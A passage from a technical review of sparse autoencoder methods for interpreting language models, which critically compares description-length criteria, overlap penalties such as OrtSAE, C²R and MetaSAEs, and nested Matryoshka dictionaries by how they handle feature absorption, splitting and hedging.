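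The condition is a reasonable requirement for what latents mean, but it doesn't imply the coding rule. Someone can understand "bird" and "animal" separately while knowing that all birds are animals, and use that knowledge to shorten a message without changing the meaning of either word. Ayonrinde and colleagues allow this for tree-shaped dictionaries, where the sender mentions a child latent only if its parent is active.

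The amount by which separate coding exceeds joint coding is a standard measure of statistical dependence. If two dictionaries reconstruct the same inputs exactly and distinguish the same situations, the criterion therefore picks the one whose latents are closest to independent. Atomic features need not be independent, and in two of the main examples of this report they are not:

| Features | Atomic latents, coded separately | Compound or absorbing latents, coded separately | Either dictionary, joint code |
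|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, independent | 0.938 | 0.954 | 0.938 |
| A and B, together on 8% of inputs | 0.938 | 0.685 | 0.680 |
| Animal on 10% of inputs, bird on 2% | 0.610 | 0.544 | 0.541 |
| Three colours and three shapes | 5.51 | 4.53 | 3.17 |

The third row adapts an example from Ayonrinde and colleagues. The "atomic" dictionary has one latent that fires on all animals and another for what is specific to birds. The absorbing dictionary has latents for "animal, but not a bird" and "bird". If each latent is coded separately, absorption gives the shorter description whenever the parent feature, "animal", occurs on less than half of inputs. Description length then favors absorption, just as sparsity does. Coding the bird latent only when the animal latent is active shortens the atomic dictionary's description to 0.541 bits, 0.003 bits less than the absorbing dictionary's. But coding the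 absorbing latents jointly as well would remove this advantage.

The last row is the network in which every input is one coloured shape. Description length favours the nine compound latents over the six separate ones, even though colour and shape are independent of each other. The three colour latents are strongly dependent, because exactly one of them fires on every input, and so are the three shape latents. Reporting each of the six separately wastes more bits than reporting each of the nine separately. With ten colours and ten shapes, the compounds still give the shorter description, at 8.08 bits compared with 9.38.

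### What the dictionary adds

A complete description also includes the decoder, which is longer if there are more latents. This extra length counts against compounds, but the sender transmits the decoder only once and a code for every input. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave the decoder's length out of their calculations for this reason.

In a model with 768 dimensions, each latent's direction takes 5,376 bits at 7 bits per entry. The nine-latent dictionary for coloured shapes has three more directions than the six-latent one, so it takes 16,128 more bits to describe. It saves 0.98 bits per input, so its total description becomes shorter after about 16,500 inputs. Researchers typically train SAEs on billions of inputs, so counting the dictionary's bits would not rule out splitting here. It would not prevent absorption either, because the absorbing dictionary has no more latents than the atomic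 one.

Counting the bits needed to describe the decoder is decisive at the sparse extreme, however. Ayonrinde and colleagues gave every possible text its own latent, but a real collection contains only a tiny fraction of possible texts. If it has a billion tokens and each token's activation has its own latent, naming the latent takes 30 bits and giving its strength takes another 7. The total of 37 bits is far below the ordinary SAE's 1,405, although the dictionary has only memorised the data. But each decoder direction is used once, so describing the decoder adds 5,376 bits per token, compared with about 0.13 for the SAE with 25,000 latents. Including the decoder therefore rules out memorisation, but it hardly discourages compounds that recur thousands of times.

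Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, build on the view of an SAE as a message but assume the sender and receiver already share the decoder. They measure the message by its L0 rather than in bits. They prove that if the best SAE at a given L0 mixes concepts, an SAE that doesn't mix them must have either a higher L0 or a higher error.

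Mencattini and colleagues argue that how often concepts occur together matters, not how strongly they are correlated. Suppose A and B are perpendicular and equally strong, and a dictionary has two latents, only one of which can fire at a time. If A occurs with B more often than without it, one latent for A and B together and another for B alone give a lower error than one for A and one for B. This is true if B is present on 60% of inputs, even if A and B are uncorrelated. Without a limit on active latents, counting bits would favour separate latents for A and B here, because the features are independent.

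They conclude that getting cleaner latents without increasing L0 or error requires different training data rather than a better architecture or optimiser. This is right in their framework, but it depends on using L0 to measure description length. In the case of two independent features, an atomic dictionary can have a higher L0 and still give a shorter message.

### Strokes, dots and whole digits

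Ayonrinde and colleagues tested their criterion on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with various widths and L0 values and compared those that reached a mean squared error of 0.0150 on the test set. They rounded the activations as coarsely as they could without noticeably changing the error, which left about 5 bits for each nonzero value. They then computed the entropy of each latent from how often each rounded value occurred, and added up the entropies of all the latents.

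The results fell into three regimes:

- **Narrow dictionaries with a high L0** learned small fragments that could belong to many digits or, at the extreme, diffuse patterns covering much of the image. Their descriptions were long because they had many strengths to transmit.
- **Wide dictionaries with a low L0** learned shapes close to whole digits, much like individual training images. Their descriptions were long because identifying the active latents took many bits.
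- **The dictionary with the shortest description** lay in between. Its latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share.

Strokes are a sensible answer. Selecting by L0 or reconstruction error would not have identified them, because the wide dictionaries had a lower L0 and all the SAEs had the same error. The experiment also produced the "bounce" that Anthropic had hoped to see in data that nobody had constructed from known features.

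But the evidence is limited, because the SAEs described images rather than a language model's activations, and the researchers judged the latents by looking at samples. The experiment shows that the criterion can find a useful level of detail, but not that it finds atoms, since nobody knows whether strokes are the "true" parts of a digit. The researchers also used a single error tolerance, and a stricter one might lead to a different level.

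Leaving the decoder out of the description length may matter more here than for a language model. MNIST has only 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, so storing the decoder at 5 bits per pixel would add about 65 bits per image for every thousand latents. Including these bits would further penalize wide dictionaries and might move the optimum to a somewhat narrower one.

### When equally sparse explanations disagree

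Counting active latents can also leave a tie between two explanations of the same activation. Suppose that a dictionary has directions $r$ for red, $s$ for square, and a third latent pointing along $s - r$, for "square, but not red". A red square is then

$$r + s = 2r + (s - r).$$

Both sides are exact and use two latents, but the left side describes something red and square, while the right describes something very red, plus a square that is not red. Latents like the third are plausible, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that an SAE with too low an L0 mixes negative amounts of one feature into the latents of others that rarely occur with it.

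A Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 latents at layer 16 contains an approximate example. Latent 16146 points almost exactly along latent 12998 minus 1% of latent 2861, so combining latent 2861 with either latent 12998 or latent 16146 can give the same vector. According to Neuronpedia's automatic descriptions, one combination is about symbols and the other is about expressing inability. Since latents 12998 and 16146 are near-duplicates, this difference may have more to do with unreliable descriptions than with sparsity.

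Description length can break such ties, because common strengths have shorter codes than rare ones. If the "red" latent usually fires at about 1, a strength of 2 takes more bits to encode, so the plain reading has the shorter description. An L1 penalty would also favor the plain reading, because its strengths add up to less.

This solution is somewhat circular, because the frequencies that determine the code lengths come from an encoder that has already been choosing between the readings. If it had always chosen the right-hand side, a strength of 2 for "red" might be common and therefore have a short code. The tie-break also selects a code only for a given dictionary, so it doesn't provide the uniqueness that canonical units require. Two different dictionaries can have equal description lengths, as those for A and B do when the features coincide on about 2.5% of inputs.

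### Description length as a training objective

Ayonrinde and colleagues trained many SAEs and used description length to choose one. They left adding entropy to the loss for future work. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) makes description length an explicit objective for interpretability methods, but leaves its automated use for later. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) seeks short descriptions of a model's weights instead of its activations.

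A natural way to penalise information during training is to borrow from variational autoencoders, which add random noise to the code and penalise it for departing from a fixed reference distribution. The noise limits how much information a latent can carry. Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, hoped the noise would lead to more general features, because it would erase fine distinctions between near-identical latents first. They tested this on the residual stream of a one-layer language model, using 2,048 latents with 256 active at a time.

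By default, public code fixes the noise level and never adds the noise in the encoder. The information penalty then reduces to half the sum of the squared activations, which discourages large activations but doesn't usefully measure information. When Baker and Li switched the noise on, reconstruction collapsed. The explained variance was 33% with the weakest penalty they tried, compared with 90% for an ordinary TopK SAE, and removing the penalty raised it only to 35%. The noise was much larger than the gap between the weakest latent selected and the strongest one left out, so two passes over the same token selected almost unrelated sets of latents. The failure therefore came from combining noise with TopK selection, and is not evidence against penalizing bits.

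The closest thing to a working version is BeFOND, from Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*. It treats each latent as on or off and has no encoder. Instead, it works out the probability $r_i$ that latent $i$ is on through repeated updates, in which latents with overlapping directions suppress one another. Its loss adds to the reconstruction error a "coding rate" for each latent:

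$$r_i \log\frac{r_i}{\pi_i} + (1-r_i)\log\frac{1-r_i}{1-\pi_i}$$

Here $\pi_i$ is a learned estimate of how often the latent fires. If $r_i$ is always 0 or 1 (no uncertainty about whether the latent fires) and $\pi_i$ matches the true frequency, this term averages exactly $H(\pi_i)$, in nats rather than bits. This is the same separately coded entropy that Ayonrinde and colleagues sum, without a term for the decoder's description length.

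Vafaii and colleagues trained BeFOND on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 to 524,288 latents. At the largest width, its best single latent classified texts correctly 78.9% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the best ordinary SAE trained on the same amount of data. On RAVEL, the editing benchmark, BeFOND scored 0.827 and the ordinary SAE scored 0.748. BeFOND also kept improving as the dictionary grew, while the ordinary SAEs mostly levelled off. If wider BeFOND dictionaries were splitting concepts badly, I would expect the best single latent to get worse.

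These tests don't measure splitting or absorption directly. The coding rate is probably not the main reason for the gains, because BeFOND also changes how the SAE infers which latents are active and how it learns their directions. A comparison method with iterative variational inference but a standard optimiser for the decoder scored 75.1% and 0.685, below the ordinary SAEs.

The bit counts above also suggest that BeFOND's coding rate would still favor "animal, but not a bird", because it counts the bits for each latent separately. Vafaii and colleagues have released their trained dictionaries, so running the first-letter absorption test on them would check this directly.

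## Do penalties on overlapping features make them more atomic?

Counting bits latent by latent still rewards absorption and some compounds. Three training methods instead add a penalty on the overlap between latents, because latents that share a part, such as "red square" and "red triangle", point in similar directions. A Labrador latent that has absorbed the dog feature, for example, can have a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the dog latent. A penalty usually lowers whatever it penalises, so the test of these methods is whether anything besides overlap improves.

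### Pushing decoder directions apart

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, start from a BatchTopK SAE and add a term that penalises each latent for its closest neighbour:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{|C_k|}\sum_{i\in C_k}\Big(\max_{j\in C_k,\,j\neq i}\cos(d_i,d_j)\Big)^2$$

Comparing every pair among 65,536 latents at every step would be too slow, so the method shuffles the latents into $K$ groups $C_k$ each time and looks for neighbours only within a group. With eight groups, any two latents are in the same group in about one step in eight, or roughly 30,000 times over a training run.

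The penalty has to act on decoder directions, because a compound latent's overlap with other latents may not show up in the encoder rows. In the dictionary with latents for "A only", "B only" and "A and B", the decoder directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), so the compound has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each of the others. But encoder rows of (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (1, 1), with suitable offsets, can make each latent fire in the right case, and no two of those rows have a positive similarity.

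In Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, 65,536 directions cannot all be orthogonal, but the unavoidable overlap is small, with a root-mean-square cosine similarity of about 0.02.

The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. At an L0 of 70, Korznikov and colleagues report 65% less absorption and 15% less composition than in an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. They also trained SAEs on layer 20 of two models, again with an L0 of 70. The table includes Matryoshka SAEs, which nest small dictionaries inside larger ones:

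| Model and SAE | Variance explained | Nearest-neighbour cosine | Meta-SAE composition | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 0.843 | 0.354 | 0.490 | 0.220 |
| Gemma 2 2B, OrtSAE | 0.836 | 0.112 | 0.340 | 0.095 |
| Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka | 0.811 | 0.148 | 0.349 | 0.015 |
| Llama 3 8B, BatchTopK | 0.769 | 0.327 | 0.461 | 0.148 |
| Llama 3 8B, OrtSAE | 0.762 | 0.107 | 0.316 | 0.070 |
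| Llama 3 8B, Matryoshka | 0.722 | 0.149 | 0.323 | 0.022 |

The penalty minimises almost exactly the nearest-neighbour cosine, so the fall in that cosine shows only that the training worked. Composition, which here means the share of variance in the decoder directions that a meta-SAE can explain, is not much more independent of the penalty, because nearly perpendicular directions have little in common for a meta-SAE to extract.

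The composition scores also have a floor well above zero. This meta-SAE had a quarter as many meta-latents as the SAE had latents, so it could copy one latent in four, ignore the rest and still explain about 25% of the variance. OrtSAE removed more than 60% of the score above that floor on both models. This is a larger proportional reduction than in the raw scores, but it is still mostly a consequence of the geometry the penalty imposes.

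Absorption is better evidence, because the first-letter test uses labels that the SAE never saw. The 65% reduction may be somewhat high, since it implies an absorption rate of about 0.09 at layer 12, while the paper's test of different group sizes gives 0.15 to 0.20 at the same L0. At layer 20, absorption falls by 57% for Gemma and 53% for Llama, so a reduction of about half seems safe. However, the test misses absorption shared among several latents. If the penalty spread "starts with S" across more latents, measured absorption would fall without the main latent firing any more reliably.

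The decompositions in the paper suggest that the penalty makes at least some features more atomic. Korznikov and colleagues looked for BatchTopK latents that a few OrtSAE latents could reproduce with a cosine similarity above 0.95. One fires only on the word "Queen", and it is approximately the sum of an OrtSAE latent for "Queen" and another for titles and royalty. Another, for "jaw", decomposes into latents for "jaw", the mouth and the letters "aw". OrtSAE still has the narrow latents, but they no longer include the general feature. Ideally, Einstein would be represented the same way, with separate latents for Einstein, German and scientist.

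The headline claim of "9% more distinct features" is weaker. The researchers called a latent unique if its cosine similarity with every latent in the other SAE was below 0.2. By this test, 9% of OrtSAE's latents were unique, compared with 1.5% of BatchTopK's. But a random direction would also pass, since its highest cosine similarity with 65,536 others would typically be only about 0.09. Dead latents, which never fire, are one possible source of such directions. When Jin and colleagues trained their own OrtSAE, 4.6% of its latents were dead, compared with 0.06% for BatchTopK. The penalty applies equally to every latent, however rarely it fires, so it may push rarely firing latents away from useful directions before they converge.

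The penalty changed little on practical tasks. Descriptions, classification with a few latents, and editing on RAVEL were all about the same as for BatchTopK. The exception was spurious correlation removal (SCR), with a reported gain of 6%, but Chanin recommends abandoning this test. In Chanin's audit, SCR scores for two ordinary BatchTopK SAEs fell as training went on, even at the usual setting. Rerunning the test on a single Gemma Scope SAE also produced enough noise that Chanin would not trust a difference below 0.031, and the penalty's gain on Gemma's layer 20 was only 0.014.

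Computing OrtSAE's penalty at every fifth step adds only 4% to 11% to the training time, depending on the group size. At layer 12 and an L0 of 70, replacing the model's activations with OrtSAE's reconstructions raised the model's prediction loss from 2.453 to 2.532, nearly the same as with BatchTopK (2.531).

### Overlap between latents that never fire together

A penalty on all similar directions assumes that similarity is a fault. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, argue that overlap matters only to the extent that latents fire together. They define the effective interference between two latents as

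$$I_{ij} = (d_i \cdot d_j)\;\mathbb{E}[f_i f_j]$$

where the second factor is the average product of the two activations. If the latents never fire on the same input, the interference is zero whatever the angle between them.

They trained several types of SAE on Pythia-160M without any overlap penalty. During training, the overall similarity of the decoder directions rose, while effective interference fell from an early peak. Ordinary training therefore seems to reduce overlap between latents that fire together and allow it between those that do not. Much of the remaining overlap between co-firing latents was constructive, meaning that their contributions reinforced each other in the reconstruction.

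Geometry alone is a poor test of a dictionary, because a model may represent related features in overlapping directions. For example, if seven latents are spaced evenly around the circle on which a model represents the days of the week, neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.62. The orthogonality penalty would push these latents out of the plane of that circle. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) proposes a more selective rule, which keeps different levels of a hierarchy perpendicular but allows overlap within a level. The latents for two breeds of dog could then point in similar directions without either containing the "dog" direction.

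But effective interference cannot identify splitting or absorption, as Costa and Tolooshams acknowledge. "Red square" and "red triangle" never fire on the same shape, so their interference is zero. After full absorption, the dog latent does not fire on Labradors, so its interference with the Labrador latent is also zero. Costa and Tolooshams's results do suggest why a geometric penalty might help, since it adds pressure on exactly the pairs that ordinary training leaves alone. They did not test OrtSAE, so this is an inference from their results and OrtSAE's.

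Less overlap may also make features easier to edit. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (*Superposition Without Interference?*, 2026) proved that in a simplified linear model, the unintended effect of changing one feature has an upper bound that grows with the average squared cosine similarity between features. They then fine-tuned an SAE with a penalty on the squared similarity of all pairs in a random sample of 1,024 latents, inserted it in the middle of Gemma 2 2B, and fine-tuned the model around it on mathematics problems. Accuracy on a standard set of word problems did not change significantly as the penalty increased.

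Miller and colleagues tested editing by replacing one latent with another whenever the first fired. In one problem, replacing the "Mike" latent with one associated with the prefix "aqua" turned Mike into Aquaman, and the model still gave the correct answer that he writes 624 pages a year. Across 12 latents for first names, a stronger penalty made such edits more isolated.

This improvement extends beyond the penalised quantity. However, the researchers retrained the model to work with the SAE, so the separation may partly come from the retraining rather than the original model. An isolated "Mike" latent could also be one of several latents for Mike.

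### Penalising the use of similar latents

*C²R* adds the latents' activity to the penalty. For each latent $i$, it finds the latent $j(i)$ with the most similar decoder direction and computes

$$\mathcal{L}_{C^2R} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\rho_i^2\,\big(\lVert Z_i\rVert_2 + \lVert Z_{j(i)}\rVert_2\big)$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the cosine similarity of the two directions, or zero if the similarity is negative. The vector $Z_i$ contains latent $i$'s activations on every input in a training batch, and $\lVert Z_i\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares.

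A penalty that sums each latent's L2 norm over the whole batch increases when a latent splits into duplicates. Suppose one latent fires at strength 1 on 100 inputs, so its norm is 10. If two latents with the same direction handle 50 inputs each, each norm is about 7.1 and the total is 14.1. L1 and L0 are the same in both cases, so an ordinary sparsity penalty doesn't discourage the split. Training can reduce the batch-wide penalty by shutting down one of the duplicates, whereas OrtSAE's penalty can only push their directions apart.

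For absorption, this term is less helpful than the paper suggests. If $\alpha$ is again the share of the parent's strength that the child's latent takes over, the sum of the two lengths is

$$P(\alpha) = \sqrt{A + (1-\alpha)^2 C} + \sqrt{\alpha^2 C + B}$$

where $A$ is the sum of the parent's squared strengths on inputs without the child, $C$ is the same sum on inputs with the child, and $B$ is the sum of squares of the child's own component. At $\alpha = 0$ the slope is

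$$P'(0) = -\frac{C}{\sqrt{A+C}}$$

which is negative. Without the weight $\rho^2$, the pair term therefore rewards the first step towards absorption. It begins to rise only when

$$\alpha > \frac{1}{1+\sqrt{A/B}}$$

Take 100 inputs of which 25 contain the parent and 5 of those also contain the child, with every strength equal to 1. The turning point is then at one third:

| Share absorbed ($\alpha$) | Pair term $P$ | Weight $\rho^2$ | Product |
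|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.24 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 7.07 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 7.63 | 0.50 | 3.82 |

Minimising the pair term alone would give one-third absorption, which is better than the full absorption that L1 favours. The weight removes the remaining absorption, because a child's latent that contains none of the parent's direction has a cosine similarity of zero with the parent's latent and incurs no penalty. The pair term varies by only 8% over the whole range of absorption, so nearly all of the pressure against absorption comes from the squared cosine similarity, which OrtSAE also penalises. In this example, C²R is close to an OrtSAE penalty that weights active latents more heavily than rare ones.

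Jin and colleagues checked the turning-point condition on their trained SAEs and found that 88.1% of 4,555 absorbing pairs met it. They describe this as a conditional theoretical guarantee, but it is easy to misread. It means that in 88.1% of pairs there was already enough absorption for the pair term to push back. In the other 11.9%, which mostly involved little absorption, the pair term alone would have encouraged more. The median value of $A/B$ was about 82, which puts the turning point at $\alpha \approx 0.10$. (The condition in the paper's main text places the 1 inside the square root, which gives 0.11. The appendix derives the correct form.)

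Removing the cosine weight safeguard improved description scores but increased overlap and made predictions less faithful. This fits the analysis, because without the weight the penalty would push unrelated latents to merge. Absorption still fell to 0.052 because the pair term opposes strong absorption.

The main comparison used SAEs with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 100 active on average. These are the means of five training runs, with 95% confidence intervals where the spread matters:

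| SAE | Nearest-neighbour cosine | Absorption | Split count | KL score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.333 | 0.191 ± 0.024 | 1.10 ± 0.07 | 0.9621 |
| OrtSAE | 0.104 | 0.082 ± 0.020 | 1.06 ± 0.02 | 0.9615 |
| C²R | 0.099 | 0.066 ± 0.019 | 1.04 ± 0.02 | 0.9628 |
| Matryoshka | 0.187 | 0.036 ± 0.007 | 1.07 ± 0.04 | 0.9597 |

The KL score measures how well the reconstruction preserves the model's predictions. It is 1 if the predictions do not change and 0 if they are as bad as when the activations are set to zero.

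C²R cut absorption by about two thirds without worsening the KL score. According to the paper's text, which describes single runs at four sparsity levels, Matryoshka SAEs had the lowest absorption and splitting scores but worse reconstruction. In the repeated runs, Matryoshka SAEs again had the lowest absorption, but C²R had a lower average splitting score. The differences in splitting are small and may be noise, so both splitting results are weak evidence.

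C²R's advantage over OrtSAE on this layer is also uncertain, because their intervals for absorption overlap. But C²R had lower absorption in all five further comparisons, which varied the model, layer or training text. The largest gap was on Llama 3 8B, where absorption was 0.041 for C²R and 0.098 for OrtSAE. Weighting by activity therefore probably helps. However, Jin and colleagues chose the strongest C²R penalty that did not harm reconstruction, and a stronger OrtSAE penalty might narrow the gap.

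The SAEs in the Matryoshka row had nearly twice the decoder overlap of C²R but about half the absorption, so overlap and absorption are different things. Within C²R, a weaker penalty that halved the average overlap reduced absorption by only a third. Applying C²R on top of OrtSAE lowered overlap from 0.105 to 0.066 but absorption only from 0.061 to 0.052. Pushing decoder directions apart reduces absorption, but indirectly and with diminishing returns.

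As with OrtSAE, the only clear improvement beyond the geometry is in absorption. Description scores were the same to within 0.001 over the five runs, and RAVEL scores were comparable. C²R scored higher than BatchTopK on SCR (0.105 against 0.035) and on targeted probe perturbation (0.023 against 0.005), which tests whether switching off latents for one class harms a probe for that class more than probes for other classes. Chanin advises against using either test because, when many latents were switched off, scores on both fell as training went on, so an untrained SAE would look better than a trained one.

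### Training against a meta-SAE

*MetaSAEs*, by Matthew Levinson, replaces the nearest neighbour with a meta-SAE, which can find parts spread over many latents. This matters for latents that combine several features. A latent that mixes eight perpendicular features equally has a cosine similarity of only 0.35 with each, so a pairwise penalty barely affects it. A meta-SAE with those eight directions could reconstruct it perfectly.

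The penalty for latent $i$ is

$$p_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert d_i - \hat d_i\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\hat d_i$ is the meta-SAE's reconstruction of the latent's decoder direction, and $\sigma^2$ sets how quickly the penalty falls as the error grows. The SAE's loss includes the average of $p_i$ over all latents, multiplied by a coefficient $\lambda_2$. With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and directions of length one, a perfectly reconstructed latent has a penalty of 1, and a latent of which the meta-SAE captures nothing has a penalty of 0.37.

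The two networks train in turns. For ten steps the SAE learns to reconstruct activations while moving its decoder directions away from the fixed meta-SAE's reconstructions of them. For the next five, the meta-SAE learns to reconstruct the new directions. Levinson trained SAEs with 20,480 latents on layer 20 of GPT-2 Large and tried nine combinations of $\lambda_2$ and $\sigma^2$. The one selected, with $\lambda_2 = 0.3$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, compares with an ordinary SAE as follows:

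- Average co-firing between latents, measured by $|\varphi|$, fell by 7.5%.
- The average fuzzing score, which tests descriptions, rose by 7.6%, from 0.230 to 0.248.
- Reconstruction error rose by 9.3%. Using the reconstruction in place of the real activations raised the model's prediction loss by 3.1%, against 2.5% for the ordinary SAE.

This method has the best-chosen evidence of the three, because its penalty optimises neither co-firing nor fuzzing. But the improvements are small, and the one in co-firing depends on the baseline.

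The ordinary SAE used for comparison had an average $|\varphi|$ of 0.00227, but the paper also reports four independent ordinary SAEs, which averaged 0.00215 and varied by only about 0.00001. The selected SAE's value is about 0.00210, which is 7.5% lower than the comparison SAE's but only 2.3% lower than the average of the four controls. The other eight combinations all have more co-firing than the controls. The 2.3% gain is larger than the variation between the controls, but it is the best of nine attempts, chosen largely by this measure. Unless the researcher measured the controls differently, the penalty had little effect on co-firing.

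The paper's significance test does not show that the penalty caused the difference, because it compares 209 million pairs of latents from one SAE with those from another. With so many pairs, almost any difference between two training runs would be statistically significant, whatever caused it.

With a stronger penalty ($\lambda_2 = 1$), co-firing rose by 2.6% to 3.8% relative to the original baseline, and reconstruction error rose by 13% to 20%. Levinson suggests that too strong a penalty forces directions apart even when their shared geometry reflects real structure in the data. The same objection applies to OrtSAE, with the weekday circle as an example.

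The fuzzing result does not depend on that baseline for co-firing, but it is modest. When Levinson paired each latent with its closest counterpart in the ordinary SAE, the new SAE's latent scored higher in 51.6% of pairs. On the larger Gemma 2 9B, the same settings raised the average score by 8.6%, but the other five configurations tried there showed no clear gain, and the SAEs had not finished training.

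The case studies make it harder to read the fuzzing gain as a gain in atomicity. The ordinary SAE for GPT-2 Large had one latent for "let", with a score of 0.641. The new SAE had three:

| Use of "let" | Fuzzing score |
|---|---|
| Suggestions, as in "Let's go" | 0.646 |
| Moving to a new topic, as in "Let me now turn to" | 0.273 |
| Giving permission | 0.497 |

The average score for "let" therefore fell, as it did for "too", which the penalty split into "too hot" and "me too". In the two examples from Gemma, one latent for "cookies" became one for baking and two for web browsers, and one for "flash" became one for sudden events and one for Adobe Flash. The Adobe Flash latent scored well, at 0.725, but the average of each family was below the score of the latent it replaced. Something other than splits like these must have raised the overall average.

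"Atomic" also has a different meaning in these examples. Levinson considers the old "too" latent flawed because it blends two senses, and wants each sense to have its own latent. This reduces blending but increases splitting, because two or three latents replace one. That is reasonable for "cookies", whose two senses share only the word. It is less clearly right for "let", whose uses are closely related, and the two latents for browser cookies look like an ordinary split.

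In principle the penalty should also discourage such splits, because latents that share a "let" component are easier to reconstruct. But a broad latent can be easy to reconstruct too, if its direction is close to an average of the directions for its special cases. The penalty does not distinguish a blend of unrelated senses from a general feature with several kinds of instance, so it could break up a useful "dog" latent for the same reason that it breaks up "too".

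The senses are also less cleanly separated than the descriptions suggest. The old "too" latent has a $\varphi$ of 0.710 with the new latent for "too hot" and 0.799 with the one for "me too". If the two new latents never fired on the same token, the squares of these values would sum to at most 1, but they sum to 1.14. The new latents must therefore fire together on some tokens, with a $\varphi$ of at least 0.14, although a single "too" rarely has both senses. For "cookies", the same calculation gives a $\varphi$ of at least 0.32 between the baking latent and one of the browser latents.

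## Do nested and tree-shaped dictionaries keep the broad feature?

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, had the least absorption in both of the last section's comparisons, although their loss doesn't penalize overlap. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) applies a simplicity pressure to the size of the dictionary by training the first few thousand latents to reconstruct every activation as well as they can without the rest. A dictionary that small has no room for a latent for every breed of dog, so it needs one for "dog".

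### The nested loss

Bussmann and colleagues put the latents in a fixed order and choose a series of cut-offs. For SAEs with 65,536 latents, these were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. BatchTopK selects the active latents from the whole dictionary once. The decoder then produces five reconstructions, each using only the latents up to one cut-off, and the loss adds their errors:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \Big\lVert x - \Big(b + \sum_{i \le m} f_i(x)\, d_i\Big) \Big\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

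Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of cut-offs, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ is the usual term for reviving dead latents. Each of the first 2,048 latents contributes to all five reconstructions, while those after position 30,720 contribute only to the last.

Take a parent feature $p$ with two children, $c_1$ and $c_2$, all perpendicular and of strength 1. When the parent is present, it is alone 40% of the time and accompanied by each child 30% of the time. The dictionary has three latents, with cut-offs at one and three. Two solutions reconstruct every input exactly when all three latents are available:

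| Latent 1 | Latents 2 and 3 | Average active | Error, latent 1 only | Error, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p$, always fires with the parent | $c_1$; $c_2$ | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| $p$, silent when a child is present | $p + c_1$; $p + c_2$ | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0 |

An ordinary SAE's loss includes only the error in the last column, so the two solutions have equal error and the sparsity penalty favours the second, which is absorption. The nested loss also includes the error of latent 1 alone, which doubles under absorption because latent 1 contributes nothing whenever a child is present.

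The nested loss discourages absorption but does not always prevent it. Absorption still frees 0.6 active latents per input, which BatchTopK can use for other features. If that lowers the summed error by more than 0.6, absorption gives the lower loss.

Nesting also gives no protection when parent and child lie between the same two cut-offs, because they then take part in exactly the same reconstructions. More than half of the 65,536 latents come after the last inner cut-off. Consistent with this, Bussmann and colleagues found that absorption was worse with three groups than with five and slightly better with ten, but ten groups harmed the model's predictions and made the latents harder to describe.

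### What nesting changes

In a small language model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, which fired on "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily". In an ordinary SAE with 1,000 latents, the female-word latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents and the same average sparsity had latents for "Lily" and "Sue", and also one for female names with no such exceptions.

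The main test used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents. At an L0 of 40, the results were:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Main latents per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Absorption falls by about 90%. This result is well supported, since Jin and colleagues and Korznikov and colleagues found falls between 81% and 93% in their comparisons. The fall in splitting is less certain, because Jin and colleagues' repeated runs showed no clear difference.

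Nesting also reduced composition. A meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance of the decoder directions in an ordinary SAE with 36,864 latents, and 42% in a Matryoshka SAE of the same size. As in the OrtSAE tests, copying alone would explain about 25%, so nesting removed a little over 40% of the excess above that level. Many latents evidently still share parts.

Matryoshka SAEs took about 50% longer to train. Their slightly worse reconstruction did little harm to the model's predictions when many latents were active. At every sparsity level, the best single latent in a Matryoshka SAE classified texts more accurately than the best one in a BatchTopK SAE. Matryoshka SAEs did much better on SCR and targeted probe perturbation, but Chanin's audit makes those two results hard to trust. As the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, Matryoshka SAEs held steady or improved on almost every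 measure, while other designs often got worse.

Nested dictionaries showed no clear advantage on a model trained to play chess, where the state of the board supplies a list of features to look for. They did slightly worse than other designs when L0 was above 150. Bussmann and colleagues suggest that 150 active latents is a lot for a model with only 512 dimensions.

### Feature hedging

The smallest inner dictionary is in effect a narrow SAE, and narrow SAEs have the fault of mixing child features into the parent's latent. In the example above, latent 1 has an average error of 0.6 when it points along $p$. If it points along $p + \tfrac{1}{3}c_1 + \tfrac{1}{3}c_2$ instead, every input has some error, but the average falls to 0.4 because more than half of the inputs contain a child. Minimising both nested errors together mixes in a smaller amount, about 0.24 of each child, and reduces the total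 error from 0.60 to 0.46.

*Feature Hedging* introduced the name for this mixing, which differs from absorption in almost every respect:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the pressure | Sparsity | Reconstruction error |
| Gets worse when the dictionary is | Wider | Narrower |
| Effect on the parent's latent | Stops firing on some children | Takes in part of the children's directions |
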